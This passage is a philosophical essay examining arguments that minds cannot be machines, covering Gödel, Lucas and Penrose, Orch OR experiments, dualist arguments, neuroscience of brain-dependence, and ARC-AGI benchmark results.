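Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reconstructs it by comparing three sets of statements. F contains what a given machine can prove, K what an idealised human mind could prove, and T what is true. Koellner assumes throughout that the idealised mind proves only truths.

If some machine matches this mind exactly, so that F = K, then the machine proves only truths and is therefore consistent. By Gödel's theorem, there is at least one truth it cannot prove, and the mind cannot prove that truth either. Therefore either no machine matches the idealised mind, or there are mathematical truths that no human could ever prove, or both.

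Gödel believed that the first alternative was true and the second false. He expected that somebody would eventually prove the first, but did not think he had done so himself. He saw that the mind might be a machine that cannot fully understand how it works. Such a mind could prove everything the machine proves, but could never prove that the machine makes no errors.

Koellner restates the question in a formal theory called EAT, which adds axioms about truth and about K to Peano arithmetic. The axioms about K favour Lucas by assuming an idealised mind that knows every truth of pure logic, including those too long to write down in the observable universe. This mind can draw any consequence of what it knows, knows only truths, and always knows that it knows them. The logician William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that Gödel's disjunction follows from EAT's axioms, and that the axioms are consistent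 with the claim that some machine matches the mind. So no argument from EAT alone can show that the mind exceeds every machine.

Timothy Carlson went further in 2000, proving that the axioms are even consistent with a mind that *knows* it is a machine. They rule out only that it knows which machine it is. Similarly, a raffle organiser can know that some ticket will win without knowing which one. Koellner thinks that people who believed they had proved that the mind is not a machine probably overlooked this distinction.

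Koellner also shows how much Lucas would have to assume. Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Knowing whether this system is consistent therefore means settling the hypothesis, which was still unsolved when Koellner wrote in 2018. A mind that could settle every such question would already exceed any machine, so Lucas cannot assume at the outset that people can do this.

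### Penrose's new argument

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose defended an argument close to Lucas's, but based on Turing's work on the halting problem. He published a different one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Adapted from a summary by Chalmers that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, it runs:

1. A mathematician supposes, for the sake of argument, that a formal system F captures all her powers of reasoning.
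2. She knows that she is sound, meaning that she proves only truths. If she is F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that she is F.
3. She concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But she reached it using only her own reasoning and the supposition that she is F, which together are F′.
6. So F′ both can and cannot prove the sentence. The supposition is false, whatever F is.

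This is cleverer than Lucas's version because she can infer F's soundness from her own without inspecting F. But she must know that she is sound, and Chalmers argues that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction. Penrose replies that mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that only the results they regard as "unassailable" need to be sound. McDermott finds that word too vague to support the argument. In 1885, for example, it would have been hard to say whether Kempe's proof was unassailable.

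The argument also has a technical problem, because it applies "true" and "know" to statements that are themselves about truth and knowledge. Careless use of "true" in such statements leads to paradoxes such as "This sentence is not true". Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, concludes that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if he uses these words without restriction, and that the usual restrictions either break the reasoning or introduce further assumptions. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, finds that no consistent theory formalises the argument in a straightforward way. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but considers the resulting argument implausible.

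Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, devised a system called DTK that permits such statements. He proved that Gödel's disjunction holds in DTK, that Penrose's argument is invalid in it, and that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. Adding stronger principles about what the idealised mind can prove did not change the outcome.

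A recent theorem seems at first to support Penrose. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider an AI system that judges whether programs always halt. It may abstain, but it never gives a wrong answer, and its users assume that it never does. Panigrahy and Sharan then write a program, like the one in the proof about the halting problem, that runs for ever if the system declares that it halts, and otherwise stops. The system would be wrong if it declared that the program halts, so it doesn't, and the program stops. The users can prove this in a few lines, so they can solve a problem that the system cannot.

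The human advantage over the system comes entirely from assuming that the system is never wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from AI in general, and their theorem does not apply to a machine whose accuracy nobody takes for granted. Nobody takes mathematicians' accuracy for granted either, which is why they check one another's proofs.

### Can arithmetic prove its own consistency after all?

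In November 2026 the logician Sergei Artemov attacked the Lucas–Penrose argument from another direction in *Provability of Consistency*. He accepts Gödel's theorems but denies that Con(S) expresses what consistency originally meant. He argues that Peano arithmetic *can* prove its own consistency in the sense intended by David Hilbert, the German mathematician who had called for consistency proofs.

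A real proof is a finite list of formulas, so its code is an ordinary whole number. Con(S) is a claim about every number, but the axioms of Peano arithmetic cannot limit "every number" to the ordinary ones, because they also hold in structures that contain infinitely large "numbers". In some of these structures, an infinitely large number passes the formal test for coding a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down. Peano arithmetic cannot rule out such a number, so it cannot prove Con(S).

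In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) describes Hilbert as treating consistency as a series of statements, one for each derivation, that the derivation contains no contradiction. Proving consistency in this sense requires a procedure that takes any derivation and produces a proof that it contains no contradiction, and a proof that the procedure always works. Artemov calls the pair a selector proof.

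His procedure first finds the complexity of the most complex formula in a derivation. Peano arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity, though not for all its formulas at once. The procedure uses a definition that covers the whole derivation to show that the axioms are true and that each step preserves truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true by that definition, it cannot be the derivation's conclusion. Peano arithmetic proves that this works for every derivation. It still can't combine the results into a proof of the single sentence Con(S), because more complex derivations need ever more complex definitions of truth.

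Artemov concludes that machines have no blind spot about their own consistency and that this dismantles the Lucas–Penrose argument.

Other logicians had criticised an earlier version in 2019. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), the philosopher Riki Heck discussed counting a theory as consistent if it proves, for each number, that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Even an inconsistent theory passes this test, because it proves everything. Artemov replied that this was not his proposal, and Heck answered that the proof in Artemov's paper was just an informal version of it. The 2026 paper deals with the problem by requiring a genuine mathematical argument for consistency, which the theory then formalises. This requirement excludes procedures that deduce the desired answer from a contradiction.

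Chow (2019), in *Forward*, considered Artemov's view tenable but not new. He wrote that mathematicians had long known of the option but tended to be reluctant to treat an infinite family of proofs as one finite proof. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extended the method to set theory and said that it does not challenge Gödel's second theorem. He placed selector proofs between checking derivations one at a time and proving the general sentence.

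Even if Artemov is right about Hilbert, he overstates the damage to Lucas's argument. Lucas needs only one statement that a person can see is true and the machine cannot prove, and Artemov accepts that the machine cannot prove Con(S). The weakness in Lucas's argument is still that nobody has shown that people can know the corresponding statement about themselves.

### Penrose's physics

Penrose is a physicalist. He thinks the brain does something uncomputable because physics does. Even if he is right, a machine that used the same physics might still think.

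With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he developed a proposal in the 1990s about where this physics operates, called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Quantum theory allows an object to be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as two positions at once. In the textbook account, a measurement makes the superposition collapse at random into one of the two. Penrose proposes that superpositions also collapse by themselves, because a mass in two positions would give space-time two slightly different shapes, and this is unstable. The superposition lasts for roughly

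τ ≈ ħ/E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The more mass is displaced, the sooner the collapse.

Hameroff suggested that the relevant superpositions occur in microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that are about 25 nanometres wide, stiffen cells and serve as tracks for transport inside them. According to the theory, huge numbers of tubulins enter a shared superposition, and each collapse produces a moment of experience. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, which would match brain waves of 40 cycles per second, the formula gives an energy of about 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules. Penrose and Hameroff estimated that reaching this energy would take about 20 billion tubulins.

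Penrose adds that the outcome of such a collapse is uncomputable. Only this claim affects the possibility argument, and it rests on the Gödel argument. McDermott and Chalmers have both said that a reader who rejects the Gödel argument has little reason to accept the rest of the theory. The experiments described below concern whether superpositions could last long enough in the brain, whether gravity makes them collapse, and whether microtubules have anything to do with consciousness. They do not test whether the outcome of a collapse is uncomputable.

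### How long could a superposition last?

A superposition is fragile because every ion or water molecule that interacts with it carries away some information about which state the system is in. Physicists call the resulting loss of quantum behaviour decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would decohere in about 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds, and a superposition in a microtubule in about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. The brain processes that these superpositions would have to influence take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second.

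Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had assumed a disturbance travelling along the microtubule in two places at once, whereas Orch OR involves proteins in two shapes at once, with a much smaller separation. With this and other corrections, they calculated a time of 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds, still 250 to 2,500 times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. They argued that ordered water and layers of charged particles around the microtubule might extend the time about a thousandfold, which would be enough. Their case therefore depends heavily on this shielding.

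In 2025 Nick Mavromatos, Andreas Mershin and Dimitri Nanopoulos modelled the inside of a microtubule as a cavity that protects quantum states, and estimated that these states last about a millionth of a second. This is far longer than Tegmark's figure but 25,000 times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. All these numbers come from calculations on simplified models. Such calculations can make the theory look more or less plausible, but only measuring microtubules at body temperature could show how long a superposition lasts there.

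### Looking for collapse radiation

The physicist Lajos Diósi had worked out equations for a gravity-related collapse much like Penrose's. In his version, the collapses jostle charged particles, which should make them give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where about 1,400 metres of rock block most cosmic rays. They monitored a germanium crystal for about two months and reported detecting 576 photons in a 2021 paper. Ordinary radioactivity should have produced about 506, and the simplest version of the collapse theory predicted around 70,000.

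The experiment rules out that version but not Penrose's own, because he never adopted Diósi's equations and denies that collapse has to produce radiation. In 2022 Diósi and several of the Gran Sasso physicists applied the result to Orch OR and judged the theory highly implausible if it relies on the simplest kind of collapse. A positive signal would have been important evidence for Penrose's physics but wouldn't have shown that brains use it.

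### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Hameroff has long argued that anaesthetics switch off consciousness by acting on microtubules. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues excited microtubules in a laboratory sample with ultraviolet light and measured how far the energy spread between light-absorbing amino acids. It travelled about 6.6 nanometres, further than the conventional theory of such transfers could explain, and two anaesthetics, etomidate and isoflurane, shortened the distance. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of a single tubulin unit, and the experiment did not show a superposition shared by billions of these units.

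In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College reported injecting rats with epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then exposing them to 4 per cent isoflurane. The researchers judged that a rat had lost consciousness when it could no longer turn itself upright. Rats given the drug took 69 seconds longer on average to reach that point. The effect was large, at 1.9 standard deviations, and tolerance from earlier exposure to the gas did not explain it. Wiest argued in a 2025 review that findings like these favour a quantum theory of consciousness.

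The rat experiment is reasonable evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. It is much weaker evidence that quantum effects are involved, because microtubules also carry supplies to synapses, and a drug that stabilises them could change how neurons respond to isoflurane without any quantum effect. Stanley Klein raised a related objection in 1995. Penrose accepts that neurons fire classically, but he never identified a change in synapses that only quantum processes could produce. To favour Orch OR over the ordinary explanation, an experiment would have to detect a long-lived superposition in the microtubules of a conscious animal and show that anaesthetics destroy it at doses that cause unconsciousness.

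## Dualism and the evidence that thought depends on the brain

Penrose thinks computers lack a physical ingredient, whereas Descartes thought any machine would lack something non-physical, which no material could supply.

### Descartes's two tests

Descartes wrote in the *Discourse* (available in English on IntraText) that nobody could tell a machine with an ape's organs and shape from a real ape. But he thought two tests would always distinguish a machine in human form from a real person.

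The first test is conversation, which even the dullest people can manage. Descartes could imagine a machine that asked what people wanted when touched in one place and cried out in pain when touched in another, but nothing more flexible. He thought conversation required more than the right organs, because magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot converse, while people born deaf and mute invent their own signs.

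Descartes's second test is general competence. He argued that a machine might do many things better than people, as a clock keeps better time, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Because he thought reason was a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion, he took great skill at one task and failure at another as evidence that a machine had no mind.

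Descartes called it only "morally impossible" for a machine to have an organ for every occasion, which in his day meant impossible for practical purposes, not contradictory. He based this judgement on the clocks and automata he knew, and the universal computer has since undercut it. Chatbots now reply sensibly to almost anything people type, which is all his first test requires.

Descartes inferred that the reasoning soul could not come from matter and that God must therefore create it specially. This inference depends on his prediction about machines being correct, and modern dualists mostly use other arguments.

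### Modern arguments for a non-physical mind

In *The Evolution of the Soul* (1986) and *Are We Bodies or Souls?* (2019), the philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that people have souls. He claims it is logically possible for him to go on existing even if his whole body were destroyed this instant. He reasons that nothing can go on existing unless some part of it does, so the surviving part would have to be something other than his body. He concludes that he must already have a non-bodily part, which is his soul.

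The weak point is the first step. If Swinburne is wholly physical, he could not survive the destruction of his body, however easily he can imagine it. People who knew no chemistry could imagine water without hydrogen, but there is no such thing. To know that survival is possible, he would already have to know that he is not wholly physical.

His other main argument is harder to dismiss. Suppose a surgeon divides his brain and transplants each half into a different body, and both patients wake up with some of his memories and character. They cannot both be him, because they are two people. If one of them will be tortured and the other rewarded, Swinburne would badly want to know which one, if either, was going to be him, and he could not work it out from a complete list of the physical and psychological facts. He concludes that there is a further fact, about where his soul went. The philosopher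 Derek Parfit replied that there may be no further fact, and that what matters is how much of a person's psychology continues. But even if Swinburne is right, he has shown only that a soul makes somebody the same person over time, which it could do without doing any of that person's thinking, such as arithmetic.

Chalmers's best-known argument, from *The Conscious Mind* (1996), is about zombies, which he defines as exact physical copies of people that have no experience. He argues that zombies are conceivable because no amount of reasoning from the physical facts reveals a contradiction in the idea. If they are conceivable, he argues, they are possible, at least in a world with different laws connecting matter and experience. If they are possible, the physical facts do not entail the facts about experience, so physicalism is false.

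Physicalists usually object that conceivability is a poor guide to possibility, as the water example suggests. Chalmers has a good reply, which builds on the work of the philosopher Saul Kripke. People who imagine water without hydrogen are really imagining some other liquid that looks and tastes like water. This explanation does not work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 24 per cent of respondents considered zombies possible, 37 per cent conceivable but not possible, and 16 per cent inconceivable.

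A third family of arguments concerns reasoning. In *Miracles* (1947), C. S. Lewis argued that if physical causes completely explain why someone holds a belief, then the person does not hold it because it follows from the evidence. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied in 1948 that causes and reasons are answers to different questions, so a belief can have both. Lewis later rewrote the chapter. Proof-checking software illustrates her point. Voltages cause everything it does, yet it accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, because its designers arranged the voltages to follow the logic. Lewis could say that the logic came from the designers. A physicalist would answer that evolution and learning arranged human neurons in a similar way, since animals that drew bad conclusions were less likely to survive.

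James Ross gave a more rigorous version in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). If a calculator has only handled numbers below a trillion, its record fits addition, but it also fits a rule that matches addition below a trillion and gives 5 for everything above. Examining the circuits does not settle which rule the calculator follows, because every real circuit eventually overheats or runs out of memory, and no physical fact determines which of its outputs are mistakes. Ross concludes that no physical process is definitely addition. He argues that because a person who adds is definitely adding, adding is not wholly physical.

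But a person's record is finite too, and it is hard to see how an immaterial mind would help. Kripke, whose puzzle Ross adapted, thought it applied equally to facts about the mind. Ross accepts that calculators give the right sums but says they only simulate adding. His argument is about understanding, not what machines can do.

Menuge (2025) argues in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* that five features of human rationality will probably remain beyond large language models and other adaptive physical systems. One is insight into truth. In his view, a model may extract a sound rule of inference from billions of pages, but it has no insight into why the rule works. If such insight affects what people can work out, researchers can test machines for that effect. Otherwise, a machine could lack the insight and still be as intelligent as a person.

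### Which dualisms rule out intelligent machines?

A dualist who wants to rule out machine intelligence must claim both that something non-physical does part of the thinking and that this thing cannot become joined to a machine. Most forms of dualism do not make both claims.

Property dualism does not imply that intelligent behaviour needs something non-physical. Chalmers's zombies talk, prove theorems and write books about consciousness, so his argument assumes that a brain could do all this without experience. He also thinks machines could be conscious. He proposes a law of nature that systems with the same causal organisation have the same kind of experience, and supports it with a thought experiment about gradually replacing neurons. A property dualist who rejected this law might expect intelligent machines that feel nothing.

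Some religious writers take a similar position. Christian Research Institute's *Digital Souls* allows that a computer could be limitlessly "smart" and still not be conscious. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, also separate ability from consciousness, but they argue from idealism, the view that experience is more fundamental than matter. They hold that only living, self-maintaining bodies are subjects of experience, so an AI is "at best a functional mimic". But they begin by imagining an AI that mimics human emotion perfectly, and their view does not rule out building one.

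Interactionist dualism can supply the first claim, because a soul that changes what the body does might also do the reasoning. Mind Matters' *Defending Why We're More than Machines* (2023) takes this line, arguing that if the soul is the basis of consciousness, rational deliberation and free will, machines probably could not become conscious as people are. This leaves open why a machine could not have a soul.

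Turing raised the same question in reply to what he called the theological objection, which holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul and that God has given souls to people but not to animals or machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered that this seriously restricts God's power. He argued that God could give a soul to an elephant, perhaps after a mutation had given it a suitable brain, and could do the same for a machine. The machine's builders would not be usurping God's power any more than parents do, he wrote, because both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates."

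Cutter (2025) develops this into a full argument in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*. He assumes that people have souls and that someone eventually builds an AGI whose organisation broadly resembles a human brain's. He then imagines intelligent aliens made of green goo. Few dualists would confidently deny that the aliens had souls, so anyone who confidently denies that the AGI has one must identify something that souls require and that humans and the aliens have but the AGI lacks. It can't be carbon, because the aliens have none, and it can't be behaviour or organisation, because the AGI has the right kind of both.

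Cutter thinks that if scientists assembled a human embryo molecule by molecule and it grew into a person, that person would very plausibly have a soul. If so, being an artefact doesn't rule out having a soul. He also considers whether souls require life, and replies that any definition of life loose enough to include the goo might also include a machine that repairs, powers and copies itself. He concludes that a dualist should assign a probability above about a quarter, though not a high one, to the hypothesis that some future AIs have souls. This seems right, because nobody knows what makes a soul join a body.

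However, a soul could have very little influence on a conventional computer. Engineers build chips so that the same program with the same input gives the same output, and a soul that changed the output would look like a hardware fault. Cutter's definition requires influence in only one direction, so a computer could give experiences to a soul that never influenced it, but then the hardware would do all the thinking. If intelligence requires a soul's guidance, an intelligent machine must be one that a soul can influence. This version of dualism would rule out intelligent digital computers of the usual kind but still allow an intelligent artefact that was more like a brain.

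The biologist Michael Levin has proposed a non-physicalist view that allows machines to have minds. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he argues that no change to the constants of physics would alter the value of *e*, yet such mathematical facts shape what physical things do. He suggests that the same non-physical realm contains active patterns, including kinds of minds, which enter suitable bodies, "whether biological, robotic, or hybrid". If he is right, physicalism is false, but minds are still substrate-independent, and engineers could build bodies for them.

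Levin's evidence includes laboratory-made organisms whose large-scale form was never selected for by evolution, and simple sorting programs in which he and his colleagues report unexpected abilities. But unexpected behaviour is common in complicated systems, and ordinary mathematics may explain it without active patterns. Levin's view is much better evidence that a non-physicalist can welcome machine minds than that minds come from a Platonic realm.

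### How could a soul move a body?

In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how a soul, if it is only a thinking thing, can make the body move. She reasoned that one thing moves another by pushing it, and that pushing requires contact and a surface, which an immaterial soul does not have. Descartes compared the soul to weight, which people imagine as pulling a stone down without touching it. Elisabeth replied that she would find it easier to accept that the soul has matter than that an immaterial thing could move a body.

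Physicists no longer assume that a cause must touch what it moves. They accepted Newton's gravity, which acted across empty space, because it obeyed a precise law. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave a better version of Elisabeth's worry. If two guns fire and two people fall, the positions of the guns and the paths of the bullets show which gun hit whom. Souls have no positions, so if two souls each decide to raise an arm, something else must connect each soul to one particular arm. A dualist can say that a basic law pairs them, but nobody has yet stated one.

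Levin answers that physics has needed something like interaction since Pythagoras, because mathematical truths affect physical things. He counts A as a cause of B if changing A would have changed B. But nobody can change the value of *e*, so it is unclear how a mathematical truth could pass this test.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) quotes a different response from Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett. They ask why scientists who found an unknown kind of event that made neurons fire would not simply conclude that they had found a new kind of physical event. This is partly a point about the word "physical", but it matters to the possibility argument because engineers could study, and perhaps use, a soul that followed discoverable laws.

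#### Conservation of energy

One objection to dualism, going back to Leibniz, is that a soul that moved matter would add energy to the body and so violate conservation of energy. Dualists have two serious replies.

The law of energy conservation has a condition. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that energy is conserved in systems whose laws stay the same over time. The philosopher and physicist J. Brian Pitts argues that if souls act on brains from outside physics, the condition fails wherever they act. His logic is right, and it means that anyone who insists that brains conserve energy is assuming that no soul acts on them, which is the point in dispute.

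The other reply is that a soul might influence the brain without exerting a force on it. When a nerve impulse reaches a synapse, the synapse releases its chemical signal only some of the time. In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neuroscientist John Eccles suggested that the mind raises the probability of release through a quantum process, without using energy. But quantum theory also predicts how often such events happen. A mind that changed the probability would cause a statistical deviation from the predicted rate, and nobody has found one.

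Direct measurements of energy do not settle whether a soul acts on the brain. Around 1900 the American chemist Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days and found that the energy in their food matched their output of heat and work to within a fraction of a per cent. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, so an error of one part in a thousand is 0.1 watts. Opening one of the channels that make a neuron fire takes very roughly 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, so a soul could open roughly 10<sup>18</sup> of them every second and the energy added would be within that error.

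#### Causal closure

The stronger argument against interaction does not mention energy. It runs:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. (This is causal closure. If physics is partly random, the physical causes fix the probabilities.)
2. Thoughts cause physical events, as when a decision to wave moves an arm.
3. Those events do not regularly have two separate, complete causes.
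4. So thoughts are physical.

A property dualist can avoid the conclusion by denying that experiences cause anything. This is hard to accept, because the feeling of pain would then play no part in why people say "ouch". An interactionist has to deny causal closure instead.

The philosopher David Papineau points out that the case for closure is historical. Many nineteenth-century physiologists believed in special vital or nervous forces, but as researchers examined living cells more closely, they kept finding ordinary chemistry and electricity. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that explained the nerve impulse by the flow of sodium and potassium ions through the cell membrane. This is good evidence, but it comes from studying parts of organisms, and nobody has traced all the causes of a single human decision through a living brain.

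The possibility argument requires only that the first premise hold for brains. If everything a brain does has sufficient physical causes, those causes produce its speech, proofs and plans, whether or not a soul is also present. The same arrangement of matter would produce them in a machine.

### What happens to thought when someone changes the brain?

Interactionists expect brain damage to interfere with thought, just as damage to a piano interferes with the music. The useful question is how much of thinking is left for a soul to do once we know what the brain contributes.

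**Stimulation.** The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on epilepsy patients who were awake under local anaesthetic, and touched the surface of their brains with an electrode to find out what each area did. In 1963 he and Phanor Perot reported that, of 520 patients whose temporal lobes he had stimulated, 40 heard voices or music, saw scenes or seemed to relive past events. Penfield nevertheless became a dualist. When the electrode made a patient's hand move, the patient would say that Penfield had done it. Penfield wrote in 1975 that no stimulation had ever made a patient believe or decide anything.

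Later experiments weaken this argument. Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported in 2009 on seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex made patients want to move a hand, a foot or their lips. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity. Stimulating an area further forward made patients move, but they firmly denied having moved. The stimulation thus produced false beliefs about what the patients had done, although an urge to move is not yet a decision.

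Some dualists add that no electrode has ever made anyone do mathematics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an electrode drives a great many neurons at once and so is unlikely to produce the specific pattern of activity that a calculation would need. An electrode can stop someone doing mathematics, however. In 2002 Hugues Duffau and colleagues found separate places in one patient's parietal lobe where stimulation disrupted multiplication and where it disrupted subtraction.

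**Split brains.** To control severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, and receives visual information from the right of the point where the eyes are fixed. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. When they asked him to choose related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled his speech had not received the image of the snow, so he made up a reason for choosing the shovel.

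Yaïr Pinto and colleagues found a different pattern in 2017. Their two patients could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, equally well in speech or with either hand, which suggests one subject rather than two. But they could not compare a shape on the left with a shape on the right. Critics suspect that one half of the brain was picking up cues from what the other half did. On either interpretation, if a soul received information from both halves, it did not combine it, and comparing the shapes depended on the fibres that the surgeon had cut.

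Anaesthetics remove consciousness, and researchers can now estimate from brain activity alone whether someone is conscious. They send a magnetic pulse into the brain, record the electrical response and measure how far a computer can compress the recording. A conscious brain gives a complicated response that compresses badly. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the resulting index on 150 people who were awake, dreaming, in deep sleep or under various drugs. A single cut-off of 0.31 separated everyone who was conscious from everyone who was not, judging by what they could report at the time or after waking. People under ketamine lay unresponsive but scored as conscious, and afterwards they described vivid dreams, so the index tracks experience and not just outward behaviour.

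In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a 45-year-old man who could not speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. They implanted 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. As he tried to talk, a computer turned the signals into text, and over eight months it got 97.5 per cent of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues tested a decoder on four people who only imagined saying sentences, and it got up to 74 per cent of the words right. These devices detect the brain's preparations for speech, so they work only on thoughts that someone has already put into words.

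In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues tried to improve epilepsy patients' memory by electrically stimulating the hippocampus. They first recorded neurons in two neighbouring regions of the hippocampus while the patients memorised pictures. They fitted a mathematical model to predict activity in the second region from activity in the first, using trials where the patient later remembered correctly. They then used the model to stimulate the second region with the patient's own pattern for successful memory. Memory improved by 37 per cent over short delays and 35 per cent over longer ones. In 2024 the group tried a simpler method on 14 patients, using one fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools. Stimulation changed performance in about 22 per cent of cases, sometimes for the worse. Both devices assist a living hippocampus rather than replace it, but they show that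 a pattern of electrical pulses can help form a memory.

Together, these experiments show that wanting, calculating, comparing, remembering and being conscious at all each depend on particular events in the brain. They do not prove that thoughts *are* those events, because a dualist can always say that each brain event causes a separate event in the soul. But each new result of this kind is evidence that the brain performs another task that the soul might have performed.

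### Is the brain only a receiver?

In an 1898 lecture on immortality, the psychologist William James proposed that the brain may transmit thought, as a prism transmits light, rather than produce it. He was right that loss of function after brain damage cannot show which view is correct, since damaging a radio also spoils the music even though the orchestra is somewhere else.

Changes to the brain can also alter the content of thought, which is harder for the receiver theory to explain. A faulty television may lose its colour or sound, but it does not give the newsreader new opinions. In 2003 Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who developed paedophilic urges as a tumour grew in the front of his brain. The urges disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour, came back when it regrew and disappeared again after a second operation. Someone who believes the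 brain is only a receiver would have to accept that these desires were not part of the signal it received.

The theory that the brain is a receiver also predicts that some neurons should fire in ways that their inputs, their chemistry and random noise do not account for, just as a radio's circuits alone do not determine what it will play next, because that depends on the signal. Neuroscientists cannot yet check a whole brain for this, but they have studied single neurons closely for more than seventy years without needing an outside signal to explain what they do.

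Even if the brain were a receiver for a non-physical mind, that would not rule out thinking machines. A receiver is a physical device, so a machine with the same structure as the brain should pick up the same signal, unless the sender could tell how a receiver was made and withheld the signal from artificial ones.

### The ARC-AGI claim

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles started by the AI researcher François Chollet, is a modern descendant of Descartes's second test. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, so a machine cannot succeed just by having read more than people have.

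In 2024 the computer engineer Eric Holloway used these puzzles to argue that minds are not algorithms. Mind Matters' *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* reports that people solved about 85 per cent of them and the best program only 30 per cent. Holloway reasoned that solving a puzzle means deriving a new principle, so a solver can be modelled as a "halting oracle", something that can tell whether any program will ever stop. No algorithm can be a halting oracle. Since people solve the puzzles consistently, he concluded that the human mind is probably non-algorithmic. He added that, on this argument, evidence could refute the claim that true AI is possible.

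The human figure was probably too high. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and Vong (2024) tested 1,729 people across all 800 public puzzles and found average scores of 76.2 per cent on the easier half and 64.2 per cent on the harder half. Programs still scored lower than people, but the gap soon closed. In December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on a partly private set of puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power.

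Chollet's team responded with harder tests. The winning program in the 2025 contest scored 24.03 per cent on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 winner scored 91.25 per cent (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The official leaderboard lists people at 100 per cent, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that about 53 per cent would be fairer.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a solver on small games without instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the test appeared in March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game while the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. The model needed fewer actions than the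 median person on 96 per cent of levels. By December, the model's successor had scored 100 per cent with such software, and the best score without such software was 81.2 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

All these systems are programs running on ordinary computers, and by Holloway's own definition such programs cannot be halting oracles. They solve the puzzles, so the puzzles do not require a halting oracle.

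The argument was flawed before any of these results came in. The halting problem is uncomputable because it covers infinitely many programs. Each ARC puzzle has a finite grid as its answer, so a program that stored the answers would solve any finite set of puzzles. Holloway conceded something similar in 2019 in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?*. He accepts that a program could reproduce any finite record of what a mind does, but compares it to a video recording and says that real intelligence should be much more compact than its output. That is a reasonable demand, and stored answers would not meet it. But the 2026 contestants had to solve puzzles they had never seen. One model with 76 million adjustable numbers, very few by current standards, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

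In a 2019 article, Holloway offers programming as further evidence. He argues that programmers reliably write software that stops when it should, and that nobody had automated their work. But programmers do not have to judge whether every possible program stops. They can stick to simple patterns that always stop, such as loops that count down to zero. Even so, they write plenty of software that hangs. AI systems now write working software too.

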